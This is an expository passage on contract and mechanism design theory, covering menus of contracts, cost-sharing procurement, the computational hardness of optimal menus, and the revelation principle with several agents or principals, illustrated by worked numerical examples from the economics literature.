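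Laffont and Martimort study a supplier that makes two goods, each at a low or a high cost. Suppose both goods have the values and costs of the supplier example. If the two costs are independent, each of the four possible cost combinations has probability ¼. The buyer could offer the menu of 8 units for 22 or 2 units for 10 separately for each good and earn an expected total of 34.

It can do better with one menu for the pair. The best such menu is:

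- 8 units of each good for 44, meant for a supplier that is cheap at both
- 8 units of one good and 3.5 of the other, for 35, meant for a supplier that is cheap only at the first
- half a unit of each good for 5, meant for a supplier that is expensive at both

The buyer earns 35.125. Linking the orders for the two goods raises the buyer's profit, even though the goods are unrelated and their costs are independent. Here each type is tempted only by the contract meant for the neighbouring type. The supplier with low costs for both goods is indifferent between its own contract and the one for a supplier with a low cost for only one, and would earn less from the contract for a supplier with high costs for both.

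Now suppose the costs of the two goods are positively correlated. The supplier is cheap at both goods with probability 0.4, expensive at both with probability 0.4, and mixed (cheap at one and expensive at the other) with probability 0.2. If the buyer guards only against lies between neighbouring types, which differ in the cost of one good, it orders none of the expensive good from the mixed supplier and 2.75 units of each good from the supplier that is expensive at both. It must then pay a supplier that is cheap at both a rent of 8.25 to keep it from posing as mixed. But that supplier could earn 16.5 by claiming to be expensive at both, since it would gain 3 on each of 5.5 units.

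The constraint between the two extreme types therefore binds. Under the best menu, the buyer now orders 2 units of any good that is expensive to make, whether or not the supplier can make the other good cheaply. This is equivalent to using the two separate menus, so the buyer gets 34 again.

Four combinations are still manageable by hand. With more, the buyer has to work out which of many possible lies are tempting, without a ranking of types to guide it. Mark Armstrong showed in 1996 that a seller of several products almost always gains by pricing out some low-value customers. Jean-Charles Rochet and Philippe Choné showed in 1998 that bunching, where different types get the same contract, is normal when types differ in more than one way, though it is an exception when they differ in only one.

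### Ties

A binding constraint leaves a supplier indifferent between two choices. In the two-type menu, the cheap supplier earns 22 − 16 = 6 from its own contract and 10 − 4 = 6 from the other one, and the expensive supplier earns nothing whether it accepts or refuses. The theory assumes that both do what the buyer prefers. If the cheap supplier took the small order instead, the buyer would earn 8 from either type, which is less than the 12.5 it got by believing every answer. If the expensive supplier refused, the buyer's average would be 13.

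The convention is partly a mathematical convenience. If the buyer had to make each type strictly prefer its own contract, there would be no best menu, because the buyer could always pay slightly less, such as 22.001 instead of 22.01 for the 8 units. Laffont and Martimort note that the principal can easily get strict preference at a tiny cost. Paying 10.01 for the small order and 22.02 for the large one breaks both ties and costs the buyer 0.015 on average, provided it has the two types' costs exactly right (see "What happens when the principal's model of the agent is slightly wrong?").

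With a continuous range of costs, no other contract is exactly as profitable for a supplier as its own, but nearby ones come close. Under the evenly spread menu, a supplier that misstates its cost by d loses d² in profit. Overstating a cost of 3 as 4 lowers its profit from 8 to 7, but overstating it as 3.1 lowers profit by only 0.01.

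## Do menus still work when the agent's effort is hidden as well?

When a supplier can lower its costs through hidden effort, a high bill may mean that the job was expensive for this supplier or that the supplier didn't try.

In the general model, the agent has a type and chooses an action. The type determines what each action costs the agent and how likely it is to lead to each outcome. The principal knows the prior over types and sees the outcome, but doesn't see the type or the action, so its payments can depend only on the outcome. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently*, use the example of a salesperson. The company counts sales, but doesn't know how hard the salesperson worked or how well their experience turns effort into sales.

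A contract is now a list of payments, one for each outcome, and a menu is a list of such contracts. The revelation principle still holds in its honest-and-obedient form, so the principal need only consider menus from which each type picks the contract meant for it and then takes the action the principal expects. But the best menu can be very hard to find, and in some settings it is no better than a single contract.

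### Firms that choose their own share of the cost

*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) studies hidden type and hidden effort together. A regulator sees what a project cost, but not how much came from the firm's circumstances and how much from slack management. The consultancy Oxera, in *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018), describes the paper's solution as a menu of cost-sharing contracts, each fixing part of the price in advance and letting the rest follow the firm's actual cost.

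Lecture slides from the Lisbon economics school ISEG define such a contract by two numbers, a and b. The buyer reimburses the cost C and adds a − bC, so the firm receives a + (1 − b)C. The share of the cost the firm bears, b, is called the power of the contract. A fixed-price contract has b = 1, and a contract that reimburses the whole cost has b = 0.

Suppose a job would cost a firm between 40 and 60 if it made no special effort, with every figure in that range equally likely. The firm knows its own figure, β. It can cut the cost by e, which costs its managers e²/40 in time and trouble that no invoice records. The buyer wants to pay as little as possible on average. (Laffont and Tirole's regulator also cares about the firm's profit, but has to pay it out of taxes that distort the economy, and this leads to a menu of the same kind.)

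If the buyer knew β, it would offer a fixed price of β − 10. The firm would cut its cost by 20, the point where the effort of cutting one more unit equals the saving, and the buyer would pay 40 on average. A buyer that doesn't know β can let the firm choose what share b of its cost to bear, between 0 and 1, and set the fee at a = 60b − 20b². The firm then gains b from each unit it cuts. After it has cut e units, the effort of cutting another is equivalent to losing e/20, so it cuts 20b. Its profit net of effort is b(60 − β) − 10b², which is largest at b = (60 − β)/20.

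| Cost without effort | Share the firm bears | Fee | Effort | Actual cost | Buyer pays in total | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 45 | 75% | 33.75 | 15 | 30 | 41.25 | 5.63 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 10 | 40 | 45 | 2.5 |
| 55 | 25% | 13.75 | 5 | 50 | 51.25 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Efficient firms choose to bear more of their costs because they expect those costs to be low. A firm with β = 60 that took the fixed price of 40 would have to cut its costs by 20 to cover its invoices, and would still lose the 10 that this effort costs its managers. With the menu, the buyer pays 46.67 on average, compared with 50 if it reimbursed every firm in full or offered one fixed price that every firm would accept.

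The buyer lets expensive firms make less effort for the same reason that it cut the expensive supplier's order in the earlier example. A cheaper firm can imitate an expensive one and deliver the expected bill with less effort, so it earns a rent that grows with the expensive firm's effort. One more unit of effort from a firm with cost β saves 1, costs the firm e/20, and adds (β − 40)/20 to the expected rent of the cheaper firms. Setting the saving equal to the sum of the two costs gives e = 60 − β, as in the table.

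Gottlieb and Moreira (2021), in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, note that economists often call this model one of "false moral hazard". The actual cost is exactly β minus effort, so if a firm must deliver a final cost of 40, its β determines its effort, and the problem reduces to hidden information alone. The buyer could even replace the menu with a single published schedule that pays C + (60 − C)²/80 for a final cost C between 20 and 60.

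The cost-sharing contracts are more useful than the schedule when luck, such as a strike or good weather, also affects the cost. The curved schedule then overpays on average, but the cost-sharing contracts do not, because they are straight lines and their average payment depends only on the average cost. Gottlieb and Moreira cite papers from 1987 to 1992 showing that, under certain conditions, the principal does as well with these contracts as it would without the luck.

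Firms may also be able to inflate their bills. In *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, Bougheas and Worrall (2001) found that the best scheme tolerates some wasteful padding by high-cost firms because this reduces the rents of low-cost firms. When audits are costly, low-cost firms get a fixed price and do not pad at all.

### Lying and then shirking

When effort is truly hidden, an agent can claim to be another type and then behave differently from that type. Gottlieb and Moreira have an example with two types of worker, A and B. Working on a project costs A 1 and B 2/3. If they work, the project succeeds with probability 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If they don't, it almost always fails. The project is valuable enough that the employer wants both types to work.

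An employer that can see whether A and B work offers them two contracts. One pays 3/2 for a success, and the other pays 2/3 for working, whatever the result. A takes the bonus, which is worth 1 to A on average, and B takes the flat payment. Each just covers their costs. A would lose 1/3 by working for the flat payment, and B would lose 1/6 by working for the bonus.

If the employer cannot see whether the agents work, it has to give the flat payment to anyone who chooses that contract. Both A and B will choose it and do no work. Lying alone would lose A 1/3, and shirking alone would gain it almost nothing, because its own contract pays only for success. Doing both earns it 2/3. Economists call this a double deviation, and checking that agents gain nothing by lying alone or by shirking alone does not rule it out.

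The employer does best to offer both types the same contract, which pays 2 for a success and nothing for a failure. B's expected pay is then 2/3, which just covers its cost, while A's is 4/3, which leaves it a rent of 1/3. If the types are equally common, the average payment rises from 5/6 to about 1.

To write the general problem, let type θ have probability μ(θ), and let F(ω | θ, a) be the probability that outcome ω follows when this type takes action a, at a cost to it of c(θ, a). Outcome ω is worth r(ω) to the principal, and the contract for type θ pays p(θ, ω) if it occurs. The principal chooses the payments and an intended action a(θ) for each type to maximise

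Σ μ(θ) Σ F(ω | θ, a(θ)) [r(ω) − p(θ, ω)],

with the first sum over types and the second over outcomes, subject to two sets of constraints:

- Σ F(ω | θ, a(θ)) p(θ, ω) − c(θ, a(θ)) ≥ Σ F(ω | θ, a) p(θ′, ω) − c(θ, a), for every type θ, every claim θ′ and every action a
- p(θ, ω) ≥ 0, for every type and outcome

The first line covers an honest agent that shirks (θ′ = θ), an agent that lies but still takes its intended action (a = a(θ)), and an agent that lies and also changes its action. With ten types and five actions, it contains 490 inequalities. The second line is limited liability, so the principal cannot fine the agent. If every type also has a zero-cost action, such as doing nothing, limited liability ensures that every type accepts, so the participation constraints can be dropped.

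### Why the best menu is hard to compute

Once the principal has decided which action it wants from each type, the inequalities are linear in the payments, so linear programming can quickly find the cheapest payments. With one type and n actions, the principal can solve n such problems and keep the best answer. With T types, there are n^T ways to assign actions to types, which is about 95 trillion for five actions and twenty types.

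Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang proved in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) that it is NP-hard to find a contract, or a menu of contracts, whose profit is within a certain small percentage of the best possible. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a contract problem. The puzzle is to pick as few points as possible in a network so that every point is picked or linked to a picked one. In the contract problem, each of the N points is an outcome worth 1 to the principal. Each point also has a worker, who can produce that point's outcome or a linked point's outcome at a cost of 1/2, and a lucky type, who produces that point's outcome without trying.

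The principal has to pay 1/2 for enough outcomes that every worker can reach a paid one. But whenever it pays for an outcome, it also pays the lucky type who would have produced it anyway. If it pays for S outcomes, its average profit is 3/4 − S/(4N), so it does best by paying for the smallest set that reaches every worker. Finding that set is the puzzle. A menu does not help, because each lucky type will pick a contract that pays for its outcome if the menu contains one. The proof only shows that it is hard to tell a best profit of 0.6782 from one of 0.6780.

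Castiglioni and colleagues proved a much stronger result for menus. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best menu's profit, even with only four outcomes and a fixed number of actions. In their proof, each type is a point in a network. If two linked types both take the action the principal wants, one can gain by posing as the other, and the payment that prevents this uses up nearly all the profit from that type. The principal therefore has to find a large set of types with no links between them, which is also a hard problem. The difficulty comes from the menu, because the best single contract is easy to compute when there are only four outcomes.

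Simpler types do not remove the difficulty of finding a nearly best solution. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers types that differ only in their cost per unit of effort, so that one number describes each type. It shows how to convert any problem with more complicated types into a problem of this kind with more actions, so that a nearly best solution to the simpler problem gives a nearly best solution to the original. In auction design, by contrast, problems where one number describes each bidder are usually much easier.

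These results concern how quickly the computation grows in the worst cases. An employer with three types of worker can try every assignment of actions to types, and if there are only two outcomes, such as success and failure, a fast method exists for any number of types.

### Lotteries over contracts

The principal can make the problem easier by offering a menu of lotteries over contracts. The agent chooses a lottery, the principal draws a contract from it and shows it to the agent, and the agent then decides what to do. In 2022 Castiglioni and colleagues gave a method for finding a menu whose profit is as close as desired to the best possible for menus of this kind, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

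Lotteries help because the principal no longer needs to search over payments. It can fix a list of candidate contracts, work out what each type would do under each, and choose only the probability with which each type receives each contract. The profit and the incentive constraints are linear in those probabilities. The list can be extremely long, but there is only one incentive constraint for each ordered pair of types, so the ellipsoid method can solve the dual problem without writing out the whole list.

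Lotteries can also earn more than fixed contracts, as the 2022 paper shows with an example. There are three equally common types and four outcomes, of which P is worth 1 to the principal, Q is worth 3/4, and R and S are worth nothing:

- Type 1 can produce P or R, at no cost.
- Type 2 can produce P, Q or S, at no cost.
- Type 3 can produce Q at a cost of 1/4, or R at no cost.

If the principal pays nothing, types 1 and 2 produce P, type 3 produces R, and the average profit is 2/3. To get Q from type 3, the principal has to pay 1/4. Type 2 can then pose as type 3 and collect 1/4 for Q, so the principal has to let type 2 earn 1/4. If it pays type 2 for P, type 1 claims to be type 2 and collects the money as well. If it lets type 2 produce Q, it loses the difference in value between P and Q. Either way, the average profit is still 2/3.

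Type 1 cannot produce S, so paying for S rewards type 2 without tempting type 1. S is worthless, but a lottery lets the principal ask for it only rarely. Suppose that type 2 gets a contract that pays 5 for S with probability 5%, and otherwise gets a contract that pays nothing. Type 2 expects 0.25, as much as it could get by posing as type 3, and it still produces P 95% of the time. Type 1 gains nothing from this lottery because it cannot produce S. The principal earns 1 from type 1, 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 from type 2 and 0.50 from type 3, an average of 0.733.

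A 1% chance of a payment of 25 would raise the average profit to 0.747. Making the prize rarer and larger brings the profit closer to 3/4, but it can never reach 3/4 because the prize must come up sometimes. The supremum is therefore 3/4, and there is no best menu.

*Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* (Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, 2009) gives conditions under which a best menu does exist, provided the principal may randomise. One condition is that as the agent's gain grows without limit, the principal's cost grows even faster. This fails for an agent that cares only about its average pay, because a prize of 25 is worth five times as much to it as a prize of 5. An agent that valued each extra unit of money less than the last would need a larger average payment as the prize became rarer, so at some point the principal would stop making the prize rarer.

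Such a menu may be hard to run. Whenever the lottery selects the 5% contract, the principal pays 5 for something worthless, so it would like to rig the draw, and the agent has to trust that it won't (see "What if the principal cannot promise to ignore what it learns?"). Still, *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 revelation principle which implies that no mechanism does better in this setting than a menu of randomised contracts.

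### What a menu gains over one contract

In 2020 Guruganesh and colleagues compared what the best menu of fixed contracts earns with what the best single contract earns, and found cases where the menu earns almost twice as much. They also proved that, if all types are equally common and face the same costs, the ratio of the two earnings is at most on the order of n log T, where n is the number of actions and T is the number of types. The 2023 paper gives cases with three types where the ratio grows in proportion to n, and cases with two actions where it grows in proportion to log T.

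The 2024 reduction paper by Castiglioni and colleagues showed that when types differ only in their cost per unit of effort, the largest possible ratio is of order n, where n is again the number of actions the agent can choose from. A single contract can therefore perform very badly when the agent has many actions. The worst case uses costs and probabilities that grow or shrink exponentially, so the ratio bounds what the principal could lose but gives little information about a typical workplace.

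In some settings, a menu does no better than a single contract. In the example of workers A and B, the employer could not profitably separate the types once their effort was hidden. Gottlieb and Moreira proved that a menu never helps when there are two outcomes, the agent has limited liability, and the agent cares only about average pay, whatever the types are.

The argument starts from any menu of contracts that pay bonuses for success, none larger than what a success is worth to the principal, and removes all of them except the one with the largest bonus. No agent leaves, because limited liability means that no type can do worse than zero. Each agent had chosen the contract that paid it most for the effort it was making, so at the same effort it now receives no more than before. The larger bonus also leads agents to work harder, and each extra success is worth at least as much to the principal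 as the bonus it pays, so the principal does at least as well with the single contract as with the menu.

With more than two outcomes, the result still holds if all types rank contracts in the same order by how strongly they reward effort. Otherwise a menu can be worth having. Suppose some salespeople are good at selling cars and others at selling vans, and trying costs each of them 1/2 (the numbers here come from one of the paper's examples). A specialist who tries sells their own kind of vehicle with probability 1/2, and the other kind or nothing with probability 1/4 each. One who doesn't try sells nothing with probability 1/2, and a car or a van with probability 1/4 each.

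The cheapest menu has one contract that pays 2 for a car and another that pays 2 for a van. Each specialist picks the matching contract and earns 1 on average. A single contract that motivates both has to pay 2 for either vehicle, which raises the average pay to 1.5.

The case for a single contract is also weaker when agents dislike risk. Removing the contracts with small bonuses makes these agents work harder but exposes them to more risk, for which the principal has to compensate them.

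The 2024 paper shows that one contract is also enough without limited liability, when the principal can fine the agent. This holds if types differ only in their cost of effort and no action's outcome probabilities are a weighted combination of the other actions' probabilities. The principal can then set payments for the outcomes that give each action any average payment. Under a menu, an agent picks the contract that pays the most on average for the action it plans to take, so the principal can replace the menu with one contract that pays that amount for each action. Every type then takes the same action and earns the same as under the menu.

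Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, studied an agent who has either low or high production costs and can choose any probability distribution over output levels. The principal can vary a contract's power, which is how steeply pay rises with output, and its range, which is the set of outputs for which it gives full incentives. Liu proved that the principal does best with either a single contract that covers the full range or a menu with some form of exclusion. For example, the high-cost agent's contract might not give full incentives for some high outputs, which makes it less attractive to the low-cost agent.

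When riskier output costs the agent more, Liu gives an exact test for whether the principal should use a single contract. It should if, knowing the agent's type, it would give the low-cost agent a contract at least as powerful as the high-cost agent's. In any optimal menu, the low-cost agent's contract is never the more powerful of the two. A principal that would prefer it to be more powerful can therefore do no better than make the two equally powerful, and a single contract is enough for that.

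### Two contracts instead of many

Menus of cost-sharing contracts are rare in procurement. Gottlieb and Moreira quote Bajari and Tadelis, whose survey of writing on construction management found that nearly all contracts there are variants of a fixed price or full reimbursement. Bajari and Tadelis's *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* attributes this to the cost of specifying a project in full. A buyer that leaves gaps in the design has to renegotiate later, which is easier if it reimburses costs, so complex projects favour reimbursement and simple ones favour a fixed price. A British regulator did offer companies a menu of cost-sharing rates (see "Have menus made firms and people report truthfully in practice?").

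A buyer may lose little by offering something simpler than the full menu. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, considered a buyer that lets the firm choose between a fixed price and full reimbursement. When all costs in the range are equally likely and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, this pair secures at least three-quarters of what the best menu gains over full reimbursement.

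For the job that costs between 40 and 60, the buyer could offer to pay either a fixed price of 40 or whatever the job costs. A firm that takes the fixed price cuts its cost by 20 through effort equivalent to a loss of 10 for its managers, so it makes a profit if β, its cost without that effort, is below 50. Firms with higher costs choose reimbursement. The buyer pays 40 half the time and 55 on average the other half, for an overall average of 47.5. This saves 2.5 compared with full reimbursement, while the best menu saves 3.33.

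| What the buyer offers | Average payment |
|---|---|
| A fixed price of β − 10 (if it knows β) | 40 |
| The full menu of cost shares | 46.67 |
| Two-thirds of the cost borne by the firm, or full reimbursement | 47.04 |
| A fixed price of 40, or full reimbursement | 47.5 |
| One contract in which the firm bears half the cost | 47.5 |
| Full reimbursement only, or a fixed price of 50 only | 50 |

The single contract in the fifth row saves as much as Rogerson's pair, so most of the gain in this example comes from making the firm bear some of its cost, and only a little from letting it choose how much. The buyer can also replace the pair with one contract that pays 40 or the actual cost, whichever is higher. Firms below 50 cut their costs to profit from the 40, and the others don't. Gottlieb and Moreira reach a similar conclusion for firms that cannot bear losses and whose costs depend partly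 on luck, and give conditions under which the best scheme is a single price cap.

Rogerson's three-quarters figure depends on how likely high costs are. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, showed that his pair of contracts can do poorly when high costs are relatively likely. Suppose costs run from 40 to 80 and the likelihood of each cost rises in proportion to its distance above 40. The best fixed price is then 50, only a quarter of firms take it, and the pair secures half of the best menu's gain.

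Chu and Sappington replaced the fixed price with a cost-sharing contract. In every setting they considered, some pairing of a cost-sharing contract with full reimbursement secures more than 73% of the gain. In the 40-to-80 example, a contract in which the firm bears half the cost, paired with full reimbursement, secures 84%. In the 40-to-60 example, the pair in the third row of the table secures 89%.

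A simple pair of contracts also requires the buyer to know less. The full menu in the example depends on the buyer knowing that effort costs the firm e²/40. Garrett studied a buyer that does not know the firm's preferences and wants to limit its expected payment in the worst case. Offering a choice between one fixed price and full reimbursement achieves this, and any scheme that would cost the buyer less for some possible preferences would cost it more for others.

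For some buyers, even the second contract adds little. Brown and Sappington (2018), in *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy*, modelled a regulator that wants electricity distributors to control the cost of local energy projects. They found that letting a distributor choose among cost-sharing policies typically gains very little over setting a single policy.

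## Does the principle hold with several agents or several principals?

In the supplier example, the buyer deals with one supplier, who sells to nobody else. When a buyer collects bids from several suppliers, or a supplier sells to several buyers, each party's best choice depends on what the others do. With several agents, honest reporting is still an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but the agents may play a different equilibrium. With several principals, a principal would want to ask an agent about more than its type.

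### Honest reporting may be one equilibrium among several

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If two bidders each have a value between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, bidding one's own value is a dominant strategy. But in another equilibrium, one bidder always bids 100 and the other always bids 0. The high bidder wins and pays nothing, and the low bidder could win only by paying 100, which is at least as much as the object is worth to them. The seller earns nothing, compared with an average of 33.33 when both bid honestly.

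The proof of the revelation principle carries over only one equilibrium of the original mechanism, so the direct mechanism may have others that the original lacked. The principle therefore does not guarantee what economists call full implementation, where every equilibrium of a mechanism leads to the desired outcome.

Whitmeyer studied what a principal must assume about equilibria for the principle to hold. Suppose the principal scores a mechanism by the payoffs the principal could get in its various equilibria. The score could be the best payoff, the worst, or something in between, as long as small changes in the payoffs change the score only a little. Whitmeyer proved that the principal can restrict itself to truthful direct mechanisms at no loss in every environment if, and only if, the score is always the best payoff. Economists already knew the "if" half. The "only if" half, which makes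 the revelation principle "a principle of optimism", is new.

In the example behind the proof, two agents each have type 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. Each reports a type, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Suppose, for illustration, that the principal gets 10 if both tell the truth, 6 if both lie and 4 if only one lies.

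Honesty and lying are each an equilibrium because an agent that deviated alone would lose 1. In the remaining equilibria, each agent lies half the time on average, and the principal's average payoff is ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 6. The principal's average payoff is therefore either 10 or 6, depending on what the agents expect of each other.

Now let each agent send a third message, C, and choose the agents' payoffs from it as follows:

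| The agent's own message | The other tells the truth | The other lies | The other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Sending C is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so neither agent lies. Once both know this, only the first and last columns matter, and there telling the truth is better than sending C. The only equilibrium is therefore the honest one, which gives the principal 10. The option to send C removes the bad equilibria even though neither agent uses it.

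A direct mechanism cannot do this. The principal gets 10 only when the outcome matches the agents' true types, so it needs a different outcome for each of the four pairs of types. Two agents with two possible reports each can produce only four pairs of reports, so none is left for C. The result is the original mechanism, possibly with the reports relabelled, and it still has the equilibria that give the principal 6. Accepting slightly less than 10 does not help, because any direct mechanism whose best equilibrium gives the principal nearly 10 also has one that gives about 6.

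The agents in this example care whether the other is lying, which bidders and suppliers rarely do. Whitmeyer reaches the same conclusion with private values, where an agent's payoff depends only on the outcome and its own type. But the theorem covers all environments taken together. In a particular environment, the direct mechanism may have a single equilibrium, and then the principal's optimism makes no difference.

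### When the principal does not know the prior

Suppose the agents know the prior, but the principal knows only that it is one of several candidates. An agent decides whether to lie by averaging over the other agents' types, so honesty can be its best choice under one candidate prior but not another. Whitmeyer proved that the principle then holds in every environment only if each type of agent has the same beliefs about the other agents under every candidate.

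When at least two agents have more than one type, this condition requires the principal to know the prior. Suppose two candidate priors, p and q, meet it. Agent 1's beliefs about everyone else are the same under both, so for any combination of types t, the ratio p(t)/q(t) can depend only on agent 1's type. By the same reasoning, it can depend only on agent 2's type. The ratio must therefore be the same for every combination, and since each prior's probabilities add up to one, p and q are identical.

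If only one agent's type can vary, the condition holds automatically, but the principal must then also be optimistic about the prior. Suppose agent 1 has only one possible type and agent 2 has type 0 or 1. The principal picks outcome 0 or 1. The principal and agent 1 each get 10 if the outcome matches agent 2's type and nothing otherwise, while agent 2 prefers outcome 0 whatever its type. One of agent 2's two types has probability 80%, and the agents know which one, but the principal does not.

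If the principal lets agent 1 choose the outcome, agent 1 will pick the one that matches the likelier type, and the principal will earn 8 on average under either prior. In a direct mechanism, agent 1 has nothing to report, and agent 2 would always give whichever report made outcome 0 more likely. If the principal always picks outcome 0, it earns 8 under one prior and 2 under the other. A principal would consider this as good as earning 8 under both only if it assumed the more favourable prior. The problem arises because the definition of a type leaves out the agents' knowledge of the prior. If the agents report the prior along with their types, the principal again needs to be optimistic only about which equilibrium they play.

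### Removing bad equilibria with money

Whitmeyer also found that the principal's outlook hardly matters if the principal can set payments freely, everyone's payoff is linear in money, values are private, and the agents' types are independent draws from a known prior. Under these conditions, for any equilibrium in which the agents are willing to take part, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truth-telling and whose profit for the principal is as close as desired to that of the original equilibrium.

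The construction first adds a small chance of an outcome rule that strictly rewards honesty, which breaks any ties. It then adds side bets between the agents. Suppose there are two agents, with types 0 and 1 equally likely. Agent 2 pays agent 1 a large sum if their reports match, and agent 1 pays agent 2 the same sum if they differ. An honest opponent reports 0 half the time, so the bet is worth nothing on average whichever report an agent gives, and it doesn't change the incentive to be honest. If agent 2 reported 0 more than half the time, agent 1 would report 0 to win the bet, and agent 2 would then do better to report 1. With large enough stakes, both agents must therefore give each report about half the time in any equilibrium.

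With private values, an agent cares how often the other agent gives each report, but not whether the reports are true. If the other agent gives each report half the time, as an honest agent would, the first strictly prefers to report truthfully. In the full proof, the stakes are much higher for one agent than for the other. The principal covers the difference, which averages zero when both are honest.

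The bets would not help in the matching example. Two liars there also give each report half the time, and each wants to lie because the other does. The principal also could not use large bets with agents who have limited liability, like the workers in the hidden-effort examples, or with agents who dislike risk.

Most of these problems disappear when there is only one agent. The agent has no one to coordinate with, so truth-telling is the only equilibrium once the principal has broken any ties (see "How is a menu built so that each type picks its own contract, and what does it cost?"). The prior affects only how profitable the menu is, which matters to a buyer that has to estimate the prior from data (see "What happens when the principal's model of the agent is slightly wrong?").

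### Agents who distort probabilities

The revelation principle also relies on agents maximising their expected gain. Under Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory (1992), people overweight or underweight probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (Phade and Anantharam, 2021) shows that the principle can fail for such people.

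In one example, the designer wants to toss a coin between two lotteries when neither of two players has an extreme type. If the direct mechanism tosses the coin, a player with a middling type values an honest report at no more than 5.7993, but can get 5.816 by claiming an extreme type. The designer can instead split the middling report into two messages, one favouring each lottery, and let the player toss a coin to choose between them. The player values either message at 5.8243 and no longer wants to lie.

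The final odds are the same as if the designer had tossed the coin, but the player judges the lottery after seeing how the coin landed. The timing doesn't matter to a player who maximises expected gain, because such a player values a mixture of lotteries at the average of the values of its parts. Phade and Anantharam recover a form of the principle by adding a mediator, who sends each player a private message, such as the result of a coin toss, before the players report their types.

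### Why one buyer needs to know about another

Suppose the supplier, whose cost is still 2 or 5, can make at most 8 units, and a second buyer will pay 6 for every unit it can get. Whatever its cost, the supplier gives up 6 from the second buyer for each unit it sells to the first. Both types will therefore refuse the menu of 8 units for 22 or 2 units for 10, which was the best menu when there was only one buyer. The first buyer's best option is to order 4 units for 24 from either type.

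In a direct mechanism the supplier reports only its cost, which is now of no use to the first buyer. The first buyer needs to know the second buyer's price instead. If that price were 3, the cost would matter again, because a cost-2 supplier would give up 3 on each unit, while a cost-5 supplier would not sell to the second buyer and would give up 5.

In common agency, several principals contract separately with the same agent. Martimort and Stole use a small example to show that the revelation principle fails there even if the agent has only one possible type. Two principals each control one action, which can be A, B or C. The entries below give the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent, in that order.

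| | Principal 2 does A | Principal 2 does B | Principal 2 does C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 does A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| Principal 1 does B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Principal 1 does C | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

An agent with one type has nothing to report, so in a direct mechanism each principal simply picks an action. They cannot both choose B in equilibrium, because either would gain by switching to A. If neither randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to choose C, and everyone gets nothing.

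Suppose instead that each principal lets the agent choose between B and C. The agent picks B from both, and all three get 1. If principal 2 insists on A, the agent picks C from principal 1, which raises the agent's payoff to 10 and leaves principal 2 with −1. Neither principal wants to deviate, so the agent picking B from both is an equilibrium outcome.

The agent never picks C in this equilibrium, but the equilibrium depends on C being offered, because C lets the agent punish the other principal for changing its offer. A lone principal could safely remove an unused contract. In Martimort and Stole's experience, the principle fails in common agency most often because of unused contracts like C. It can also fail because one principal may want the agent to lie to the other.

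With several principals, the agent still only needs to report its type if its preferences over one principal's contracts do not depend on what it gets from the others. This condition fails for a buyer choosing between two sellers of similar goods, because how much the buyer wants from one seller depends on what it gets from the other.

### Menus that keep their unused contracts

Michael Peters and, independently, Martimort and Stole proved the menu theorem, a replacement for the revelation principle in games with several principals. For any equilibrium of a game in which the principals can use any mechanisms, there is an equilibrium with the same outcome in which each principal just offers a menu. As with the taxation principle, the proof replaces each mechanism with the list of contracts its messages could lead to.

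With the menu theorem, economists do not have to consider every possible form of communication, but the theorem narrows the search much less than the revelation principle does. A menu may need more contracts than the agent has types, as in the example, where one type needs a choice of two contracts. The theorem also does not determine which menus the principals will offer or what the agent will choose from them.

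Each principal can still use the revelation principle to find its best reply to the others' menus. Feng (2026), in *Decomposing Common Agency*, developed this into a general method for cases where a principal cares only about its own contract and the agent's type. For each contract a principal might offer, the method calculates the most each type could get by combining that contract with something from the rivals' menus. This reduces the principal's problem to an ordinary menu problem, just as the second buyer's price turned costs of 2 and 5 into a cost of 6.

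The separate solutions must then be compatible. A single principal can assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, but two principals may want an indifferent agent to do different things. Feng gives an example in which each principal's rule is a best reply to the other's, yet no way of breaking the ties makes the pair an equilibrium. If the agent is never indifferent between different outcomes, this cannot happen, and the method finds every equilibrium in which each contract on each menu is chosen by some type of agent. It misses equilibria that depend on contracts no type chooses, which Feng calls "strategic shields".

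The menu theorem also assumes that the agent's choice determines what each principal does. Some contracts leave the principal a range of actions, as an adjustable-rate mortgage does for the lender. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2022) studies four versions of such contracts, which differ in whether the offers and the agent's messages are public. The theorem partly holds when both are private and fails in the other three versions (see "What if the principal cannot promise to ignore what it learns?").

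### Asking the agent about the other offers

A principal could also keep the direct mechanism but ask the agent to report both its type and the mechanisms that the other principals have offered. Those mechanisms may in turn depend on what the agent reports about the first principal's mechanism, so a full description of either never ends. In 1999, Larry Epstein and Michael Peters constructed a language that can describe every mechanism, including such circular ones, as the limit of a series of ever larger sets of messages. With this language, a revelation principle holds again for several principals.

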